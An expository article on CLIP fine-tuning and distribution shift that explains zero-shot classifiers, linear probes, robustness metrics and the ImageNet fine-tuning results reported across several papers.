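# Robustness of fine-tuned vision models to distribution shift, and whether preserving pre-trained features improves transfer

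## CLIP, fine-tuning and two kinds of unfamiliar test data

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a list. For most of the 2010s, researchers built classifiers by training a neural network on hand-labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Such a network can output only the labels it was trained on, and its accuracy tends to drop when the test images differ in style or setting from the training photographs, a situation known as distribution shift. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can sort images into any list of classes a user writes down, without labelled examples of them, and it handles unusual pictures of familiar things better than earlier models did.

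Users who want higher accuracy on a particular dataset still train CLIP further on that dataset, which is called fine-tuning. This raises accuracy on that dataset but often lowers it on other data. Researchers have since published many papers on why this happens and whether keeping the fine-tuned model's weights, features or outputs close to the original's prevents the drop.

### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

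CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), consists of two neural networks trained together. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized Vision Transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a large one with patches 14 pixels wide.

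The training data were 400 million images, each paired with the text that accompanied it on the internet. To cover many subjects, the team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

Each training step used a batch of N = 32,768 image–text pairs. The encoders produce a vector for each image and each text, and the training code computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of the resulting N × N similarities, only N belong to true pairs. The loss function is a cross-entropy for matching each image to its text and each text to its image. Minimising it raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones, which is why the objective is called contrastive. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word for word, but that model learned ImageNet's classes three times more slowly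 than one that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing this simpler word prediction with the contrastive objective made training more efficient by a further factor of about four.

Classification reuses the same similarity. For k classes, the user writes a caption *s<sub>j</sub>* for each, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption lies closest to the image:

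$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,k\}} \; \langle g(x),\, h(s_j) \rangle$$

Here *g* is the image encoder, *h* is the text encoder, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity when both vectors have length one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that if the k text vectors are the columns of a matrix W<sub>zero-shot</sub>, the class scores are g(x)<sup>⊤</sup>W<sub>zero-shot</sub>. The text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier, and it is no longer needed once the matrix has been computed.

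CLIP used in this way, without fine-tuning, is called the zero-shot model. The term can mislead because in older computer vision work it referred to object categories absent from training, whereas Radford and colleagues use it for datasets absent from training. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled training set, but its training data almost certainly included pictures of lemons.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the captions are worded. For example, ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called a crane, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Adding "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different wordings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model then reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. The zero-shot model was weak on specialised material such as satellite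 images and German traffic signs, which is one reason to fine-tune it.

### The linear probe and end-to-end fine-tuning

The model is f(x) = g(x; V)<sup>⊤</sup>W, where g is the image encoder with parameters V, and W is the linear classifier on top, with one column per class. Training on labelled data can update W alone or both V and W.

A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only W, using logistic regression on the vectors that the encoder computes, called its features. Because the features cannot change, the probe's accuracy measures how well a linear boundary can separate the classes in the pre-trained features. Radford and colleagues evaluated CLIP with probes for this reason, arguing that training the encoder too could hide failures of pre-training by repairing the features.

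End-to-end fine-tuning changes V and W together by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means this procedure with no added constraint. It usually gives the highest accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning. For the best-performing CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy of 76.6% for their zero-shot version, 85.2% for a linear probe and 86.2% after end-to-end fine-tuning.

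Wortsman and colleagues start W at W<sub>zero-shot</sub>, so the model is exactly the zero-shot model before training begins. W could also start from random numbers, or from a linear probe fitted before end-to-end training. The starting value hardly matters when fitting the probe, because logistic regression is a convex problem and reaches the same optimum from any start if run to completion. End-to-end training has no such guarantee, so the starting value of W can affect the final encoder.

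Ordinary fine-tuning changes CLIP's image vectors but not its text vectors, so the two may no longer line up, as Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. A classifier made from class names can then fail on a dataset even though the image features still separate its classes well, which a fresh linear probe would show. A drop in zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning could therefore mean either that the features are damaged or only that they no longer match the text vectors.

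### The same classes in different images

The textbook account of unfamiliar test data is covariate shift, "covariate" being the statistician's word for an input variable. Let *x* be an image and *y* its label, with S the distribution that supplies the training data and T the one that supplies the test data. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, state the condition that most work on robust fine-tuning assumes:

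$$P_S(x) \neq P_T(x), \qquad P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$$

The images change while the relation between image and label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons, where a cartoon of a cat is still labeled "cat".

Here, reference data come from the distribution a model is fine-tuned on, and shifted data are test images of the same classes from another distribution. Many papers call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Wortsman and colleagues avoid those terms because the zero-shot model has not trained on the reference data either. ImageNet is the usual reference dataset, and five shifted versions of it recur in the literature. The details below come from Wortsman and colleagues and from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining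 Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*.

- **ImageNet-V2** is a fresh test set whose makers imitated the original collection process as closely as they could.
- **ImageNet-R** holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, sculptures, origami, toys) of 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-A** consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
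- **ObjectNet** shows objects in odd poses, against odd backgrounds and from odd angles; 113 of its 313 classes also occur in ImageNet, and only those count.

Two more sets come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shifts in real applications. Each has its own reference data, so neither uses ImageNet.

- **iWildCam** contains camera-trap pictures of 182 animal species, with test cameras at locations absent from the training set.
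- **FMoW** contains satellite images in 62 land-use categories, with test images that differ from the training images in place and date.

Wortsman and colleagues call these shifts natural because nobody altered the images after taking them. Hwang and colleagues also use synthetic shifts, from three datasets. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are software conversions of ImageNet's validation images, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity.

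None of these sets fits the definition perfectly. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the class proportions P(y) change along with the images. That alone does not disqualify them, because a change in class proportions can overlap with covariate shift (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). ObjectNet is slightly harder to classify because its labelling rule seems close to ImageNet's but not identical. Its makers named some classes differently, and using their names raises zero-shot accuracy by 2.3 points.

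### A different dataset with different classes

In cross-dataset transfer, a model fine-tuned on one dataset is tested on another with its own set of classes. Mukhoti and colleagues use ImageNet and the nine smaller datasets below.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | Photographs of car models | 196 | 8,144 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 |
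| CIFAR-100 | Small images of animals, plants and objects | 100 | 50,000 |
| DTD | Textures found in the wild | 47 | 1,880 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images of landscapes | 10 | 19,600 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 26,640 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grayscale | 10 | 60,000 |
| RESISC45 | Remote-sensing scenes | 45 | 18,900 |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 10 | 73,257 |

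Yuan and colleagues use several of the same datasets and add STL-10, natural photographs in ten classes.

This kind of test goes beyond covariate shift in the strict sense. The definition compares P<sub>S</sub>(y|x) with P<sub>T</sub>(y|x), which requires the same set of labels on both sides, but here the set changes. Merging the two lists does not solve this, because the same image can have different labels under the two datasets' rules, so P(y|x) changes as well. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which presents a fashion dataset and sorts the types of shift in it, calls a change in P(y|x) concept drift and distinguishes it from covariate shift. In practice, the fine-tuned matrix W also has no columns for the new classes, so the tester must replace it with one built from class names or by training a probe.

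Papers often group the two tests under the label "OOD". Yuan and colleagues list ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and cross-task zero-shot accuracy together in their introduction, although they report the two tests separately in their experiments. Which test a dataset provides depends on what the model was fine-tuned on. ImageNet-R is shifted data for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, but it tests transfer in Yuan and colleagues' transfer experiment, where the model was fine-tuned on EuroSAT.

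Class lists can also overlap. Every CIFAR class falls within ImageNet's classes, so Mukhoti and colleagues leave CIFAR out when they measure how fine-tuning on ImageNet affects other tasks. EuroSAT and RESISC45 both label aerial scenes by land use, although Yuan and colleagues describe EuroSAT's classes as disjoint from those of all their test datasets. Results on that pair are therefore weaker evidence about new classes than "disjoint" implies.

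### One class through both tests

ImageNet has a single label for all street signs. If CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet and then tested on a pencil drawing of a street sign from ImageNet-Sketch, the correct label is still "street sign" and the fine-tuned W still applies. The model only has to recognise the object without colour or background.

GTSRB has separate classes for 50 km/h and 30 km/h limits, but the fine-tuned classifier could at best label both "street sign". To test it on GTSRB, the tester has to supply 43 new columns, one for each class. This takes some work, since Radford and colleagues found no class names in the released version of the dataset. Success then depends on whether the encoder's features still differ between one sign and another, and the ImageNet labels don't require the encoder to keep those differences. A linear probe on CLIP's features beat one on the best ImageNet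 model's features by 14.7 points on GTSRB, and Radford and colleagues conjectured that ImageNet's single label for street signs might encourage a network to collapse the detail within that class. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could have the same effect on CLIP.

So a model might still recognise sketched signs but no longer tell one sign from another. The opposite can also happen, as the linear probe shows. A probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so a new GTSRB classifier built on that encoder is as accurate as before. But when Radford and colleagues fitted a probe to ImageNet, average accuracy on shifted data fell slightly, and the loss came entirely from W.

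The question is whether fine-tuning can improve a model on one dataset without making it worse on others. Those other datasets must include both new images of the same classes and images of new classes. The natural baseline is the zero-shot model, which anyone who fine-tunes CLIP already has.

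## How robustness and cross-dataset transfer are scored

The difference in accuracy between a fine-tuned model and its zero-shot starting point can be hard to interpret on shifted data, because fine-tuning also raises reference accuracy, and models with higher reference accuracy tend to do better on shifted data anyway. When the test data contains new classes, the score also depends on which classifier the tester attaches to the encoder.

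### Relative and effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed two measures after testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Relative robustness is the plain difference. For a model f′ derived from a model f, it is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f') - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)$$

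Here f is the zero-shot model and f′ is its fine-tuned version, so a negative τ means that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on shifted data. The ImageNet-RIB benchmark of Hwang and colleagues averages such differences over several datasets. τ differs from a new method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, which can be large even when the method is less accurate than the zero-shot model.

Effective robustness takes reference accuracy into account. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% reference and 75% shifted accuracy, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is ahead on both test sets, yet it loses 14 points under the shift where the first loses five. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond what a typical model with the same reference accuracy would reach:

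$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f))$$

The function β is the prediction for a typical model, and it comes from data. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard ImageNet models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, plotted shifted against reference accuracy, and fitted a straight line. Accuracies cannot go below 0 or above 1, which bends any trend near the ends, so they first applied the logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches that interval over the whole number line. With expit as the inverse of the logit, the baseline is

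$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

where the regression supplies w and b. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (0.95). For a shifted set that covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed reference accuracy on the same classes.

An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Let w = 1 and b = −1, so that logit(shifted) = logit(reference) − 1. Subtracting 1 from a logit divides the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.72. A zero-shot model with 70% reference accuracy has odds of 2.33 to 1. Dividing by 2.72 gives odds of 0.86 to 1, or a baseline of 46.2%. The model reaches 60% on shifted data, so its effective robustness is 13.8 points. Its fine-tuned version scores 80% on reference data and 62% on shifted data. The baseline for 80% is 59.5%, so effective robustness falls to 2.5 points even though shifted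 accuracy rises by 2 points.

| Invented model | Reference | Shifted | Baseline β | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70 | 60 | 46.2 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 80 | 62 | 59.5 | 2.5 | +2 |
| Zero-shot, with a fifth of its answers replaced by wrong ones | 56 | 48 | 31.9 | 16.1 | −12 |

Fine-tuning made this model better on shifted data but removed most of its effective robustness. The fine-tuned model is still the better choice of the two for sketches. Its lower effective robustness means that it now behaves much like a model trained only on the reference data. To keep its 13.8-point lead, it would have needed 73.3% on shifted data.

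The last row shows that effective robustness can mislead when used by itself, since spoiling a fifth of the answers raises it. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful technique to score above zero on both effective and relative robustness. In their tests, models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a classifier on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Effective robustness is also limited at high accuracy. At 95% reference accuracy this baseline is 87.5%, so no model could be more than 12.5 points above it, and some decline in effective robustness results from this limit alone.

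### Where the baseline fits and where it fails

This scoring method depends on reference accuracy being a good predictor of shifted accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to Vision Transformers. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, which is very close to the logit, and fitted a line, with R² values of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW. Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or training on a random subset of the data moved models along the line but rarely off it. This regularity makes a model well above the line, such as zero-shot CLIP, stand out.

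Some shifts have no such line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose test images come from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On the camera-trap pictures of iWildCam, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed one trend (R² of 0.881) and models trained from scratch followed another, much looser one (0.536), so β depends on which models go into the fit. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Weaker models score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the two sides separately. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation can even reverse when models memorise noisy training data, so that higher reference accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. Relative robustness needs no baseline, so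 it remains usable in all these cases.

### Scoring transfer to new classes

When a dataset has its own class list, the simplest test uses the original text encoder to build a classifier from the new class names, then compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy with the zero-shot model's. This measures the accuracy available to a user who has class names but no labelled images. It can understate how well the fine-tuned image encoder still separates the classes, because the image vectors may no longer line up with the text vectors.

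An extreme case makes the problem clear. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except rotate every image vector by the same orthogonal matrix R. The text classifier would now compute ⟨R g(x), h(s<sub>j</sub>)⟩, and its accuracy could drop to chance. But a linear classifier with columns R h(s<sub>j</sub>) would give

$$\langle R\,g(x),\, R\,h(s_j)\rangle = \langle g(x),\, h(s_j)\rangle$$

and reproduce every one of the original predictions. The encoder would have lost no ability to separate classes, although a test with class names would suggest that it had lost nearly all of it. Real fine-tuning is messier than a rotation, but drift of this kind is part of what the text-classifier score picks up.

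Mukhoti and colleagues avoid the text vectors by fitting a fresh linear probe to each encoder. With A<sub>LP</sub>(g, D) for the probe accuracy of encoder g on dataset D, their measure is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}}(D) = A_{\mathrm{LP}}(g_{\text{fine-tuned}}, D) - A_{\mathrm{LP}}(g_{\text{original}}, D)$$

where D is a dataset that played no part in the fine-tuning. A negative value is what they call concept forgetting, and a positive value means that training on one dataset helped with another. The tester chooses D. Nobody outside OpenAI can list what CLIP saw in pre-training, so Δ<sub>LP</sub> can only sample its knowledge one dataset at a time. Mukhoti and colleagues do this for six fine-tuning methods, with results that belong to the later comparison of methods.

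Δ<sub>LP</sub> also has limitations. A value near zero means that a user with plenty of labels could build an equally good classifier. It does not mean that the class names still work, because the probe learns from labelled images of the new classes, often tens of thousands of them. Δ<sub>LP</sub> also counts classes as forgotten if a linear boundary can no longer separate them, even when a curved one could. Together, the two tests can distinguish misalignment with the text encoder, which lowers only the accuracy with class names, from damage to the features, which lowers both accuracies.

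Some comparisons express the result as a percentage of the original accuracy, 100 × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before). This ratio is easy to read, but the same drop in percentage points counts for more on datasets where the original accuracy was low. A fall from 10% to 5% counts as losing half the accuracy, while a fall from 95% to 90% counts as losing about a twentieth. The ratio also doesn't correct for chance. On a ten-class dataset, a model that falls from 50% accuracy to random guessing, which is about 10%, still scores 20%.

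Variation between training runs can also make these scores unreliable. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP to favour texts that could replace an image for blind readers, then checked how well it still classified ordinary datasets. On CIFAR-100, the original model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 61.5%. Updating all the weights halved this to 30.9%, but the 95% confidence interval over five random seeds was ±25 points, so the model may have kept anywhere from about 10% to 91% of its original score. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, the score was 55.6%, with an interval of ±2.5 points.

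Another common protocol, from research on prompt learning, is to train on 16 images from each ImageNet class (16,000 in all, about 1.25% of the training set) and then test on ten other datasets without further training. *Improving Zero-Shot Generalization for CLIP with Synthesized Prompts* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) follows the version used for CoCoOp, an earlier prompt-learning method. The ten datasets are Caltech101 (general objects), Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, Flowers102, Food101, FGVC Aircraft, SUN397 (scenes), DTD (textures), EuroSAT (satellite images) and UCF101 (human actions). The usual summary is the average accuracy over the ten.

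Many methods tested in this way leave both encoders frozen and train only a few vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a". For them, the Δ<sub>LP</sub> of the image encoder is zero by construction. If their ten-dataset average drops, it is because the learned prompt suits ImageNet but not the other class lists, and the encoder has lost no visual knowledge. The protocol is probably lenient on end-to-end fine-tuning, because training on 16,000 images would change the encoder less than training on the full set. Some of the class lists also overlap with ImageNet's. Oxford Pets consists of cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet has over a hundred dog classes.

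### Miscalibrated scores for absent classes

Accuracy can also collapse because of the scores the classifier assigns, even when the features are fine. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a classifier on some of the classes it already knew, using images in a new visual style, then tested it on all of those classes in that style. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on half the classes of ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, and CLIP ViT-B/32, with a classifier built from class names, on half the classes of eight datasets in the VTAB collection. A third experiment used Office-Home, which has 65 classes of household and office objects in four styles, with 30 classes for fine-tuning.

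Average accuracy across ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes used for fine-tuning, but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes absent from it. Mai and colleagues tested the features separately by computing the mean feature vector of each class from held-out images and assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean. By this measure, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%, whereas the first measure seems to show severe forgetting.

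They found the fault by splitting the classifier's output into two factors. Let U be the set of absent classes and c one of them. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = p(U \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, U)$$

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any class absent from the fine-tuning set, and the second is the probability of the correct class among those absent classes. When the classifier had to choose only among absent classes, its accuracy improved early in fine-tuning and then held steady. But the first factor fell sharply, so the classifier gave most images of absent classes a label from the fine-tuning set.

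The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains much of this. For the column w<sub>c</sub> of the classifier and a training image x with label y, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = \big(p(c \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[y = c]\big)\, g(x)$$

An absent class is never the label, so the indicator is always zero and every step pushes w<sub>c</sub> away from the features of the training images. This push is similar for all absent classes, and Mai and colleagues observed that their columns moved in nearly the same direction. On images of absent classes, the score of the correct class and that of the closest competing absent class fell together. The absent classes kept their order relative to each other, but all their scores fell below those of the fine-tuning classes.

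Adding a constant to every absent class's score should then undo the damage, and it largely does. Mai and colleagues estimated the constant in two ways without images of the absent classes. One uses the average gap, on the training images, between the scores of absent classes and those of wrong fine-tuning classes. The other treats some fine-tuning classes as absent and looks for the constant that balances the two groups. They also report a constant chosen on the test data, as an upper limit. Each cell below gives accuracy on the fine-tuning classes, then on the absent ones.

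| | ImageNet-R and Sketch | VTAB (CLIP) | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| Constant from average score gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
| Constant from pretend-absent classes | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
| Constant chosen on test data | 73.6 / 47.6 | 75.6 / 62.8 | 79.1 / 66.9 |

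On ImageNet-R and Sketch, both estimates of the constant recover more accuracy than was lost. With CLIP, the constant estimated from the score gap recovers only half of the 18 points lost on absent classes, and the one estimated from pretend-absent classes is too large, leaving accuracy on the fine-tuning classes 12 points below where it began. With the constant chosen on test data, accuracy is higher than the original model's on both groups of classes, so a good value exists, but it is harder to find without test data.

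The result also depends on the optimiser and on which classes are used for fine-tuning. With stochastic gradient descent, it held for every learning rate and weight decay that Mai and colleagues tried, but adaptive optimisers such as Adam damaged the model unless both settings were small. When they fine-tuned only on dogs or other animals, performance on absent classes such as trucks and televisions improved less than with a random split but did not collapse.

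This finding does not carry over directly to cross-dataset transfer. In these experiments, the absent classes shared a label list with the fine-tuning classes, and mostly a visual style too, so adapting to sketches of some objects could help with sketches of others. In the usual transfer test, the tester discards the old classifier and the model predicts only the new dataset's classes. Classes found only in the fine-tuning set are no longer options, so this bias cannot explain a drop in performance. The bias would return if someone merged the two lists, for example to use one model for everything.

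### What the zero-shot model has already seen

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP learned from the web, which has plenty of drawings. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked where CLIP's effective robustness comes from. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels. Both models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's, so language supervision was not the source. They then trained a model on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, using an image-only method and class labels found by simple text matching. This model had nearly as much effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on the same images. That leaves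 the choice of training images as the main cause, but the experiments don't settle whether the images' variety or their resemblance to the test sets matters.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for images resembling the test images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of the kind CLIP used (OpenAI's own is private). They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images there, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then took a smaller version of LAION with 201 million images, removed the 8.3 million that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch dropped from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same reference accuracy would reach only about 14%, so they concluded that close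 matches explain little of CLIP's advantage.

Removing close matches does not remove the style, however. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and chairs may stay in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in a set pruned by the 2023 method, around 11 million, were still renditions such as drawings and paintings. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used them to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. CLIP trained on these images averaged 21.98% across seven rendition test sets, while CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of the same size averaged 40.66%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised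 the score to 40.48%.

The 2024 experiment is better evidence about sketches and paintings because it removes those styles from the training data entirely. It does not show that all of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen similar images, because the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION when tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. So a drop on ImageNet-Sketch after fine-tuning is largely a loss of what CLIP had learned from examples, much like a drop on a dataset with new classes, while a drop on ObjectNet is closer to a loss of robustness in the usual sense.

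Overlap also affects the baseline β. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that ImageNet accuracy is a fair yardstick only for models trained on ImageNet. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference instead, the ranking reversed and the ImageNet models appeared more robust than the YFCC ones. Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on a test set drawn from the web data:

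$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

This raised the R² of the prediction for ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 for models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures of the two. The table gives average effective robustness in points over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet for CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained.

| CLIP models | ImageNet as only reference | Two references |
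|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC, zero-shot | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on YFCC, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| Trained on LAION, zero-shot | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.29 | 2.01 |

When ImageNet is the only reference, fine-tuning seems to remove a clear advantage. With two references, the zero-shot models had hardly any advantage before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned LAION models come out slightly ahead. These are group averages, not matched pairs, and the regression included the zero-shot models, which pulls their averages towards zero. But adding the second reference also reduced the advantage of LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and kept out of the regression, from 22.59 to 1.30. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains renditions too. If so, accuracy on it already reflects some skill with drawings, and the correction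 removes the same familiarity that the 2024 experiment exposed. None of this affects relative robustness, because a model whose accuracy on sketches falls after fine-tuning is worse for sketches, whatever made the zero-shot model good at them.

### Prompts and hyperparameters

The zero-shot accuracy in these comparisons depends on how the captions are worded, so a paper that uses plain captions for its zero-shot model compares its method with a weaker baseline. Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred combinations of templates, class names, synonyms and even random words around the name, and accuracy varied a good deal. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would, as in the last row of the invented example. A fair comparison uses the same captions for the zero-shot model and for the classifier that fine-tuning starts from.

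Fine-tuning requires choosing settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in these settings substantially altered accuracy on shifted data, and that researchers could not identify the best settings from reference accuracy. This tempts them to choose settings by their accuracy on the shifted test sets, but the reported figure is then the best of several attempts. A user who does not know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like cannot choose settings this way.

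In the calibration experiment by Mai and colleagues, the constant chosen on the test data gave 69.3% accuracy over all classes on the eight VTAB datasets. The two constants estimated without the test data gave 66.8% and 57.4%. Differences between fine-tuning methods are often no larger than these gaps of 2.5 and 11.9 points.

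## What ordinary fine-tuning does to accuracy on other data

In most published comparisons, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it worse at recognising sketches, renditions and unusual photographs of the same objects. Fine-tuning it on camera-trap or satellite pictures instead raises accuracy on both the shifted data and the reference data. The outcome depends mainly on how accurate the zero-shot model already was on the shifted data and how much it can learn from the reference data.

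### The 2021 result on ImageNet

Most later work starts from a measurement that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2021. They tested ViT-L/14@336, a version of CLIP's large Vision Transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide, before and after training it on ImageNet. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | End-to-end fine-tuning | Change, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
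| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

The average combines a clear gain on one dataset with losses on four. Accuracy rises on ImageNet-V2, the closest imitation of ImageNet, and falls most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The error rate on ImageNet-A rises from 22.3% to 34.6%, or about 55% more mistakes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs, so the losses are not limited to artistic styles like those in ImageNet-R. These photographs were selected because they fooled a ResNet-50, and fine-tuning on ImageNet may make CLIP rely more on the same misleading cues.

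The linear probe gains almost as much on ImageNet and loses only 0.8 points on the shifted average. Most of the loss therefore appears only when training also changes the encoder. But freezing the encoder does not always prevent a large drop. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the linear classifier, accuracy on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, still fell from 95.8% to 66.5%.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

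The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the training set), once at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and once at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, where the model trained at the higher rate did worse. Increasing the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 8 points on shifted data. Random cropping, flipping and colour changes during training did not change the trend.

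The two models therefore differ little in reference accuracy, and over the wider range the less robust one scores higher. How much accuracy CLIP loses on other data also depends on the fine-tuning settings, since a tenfold change in one setting can matter more than the average loss in the table above.

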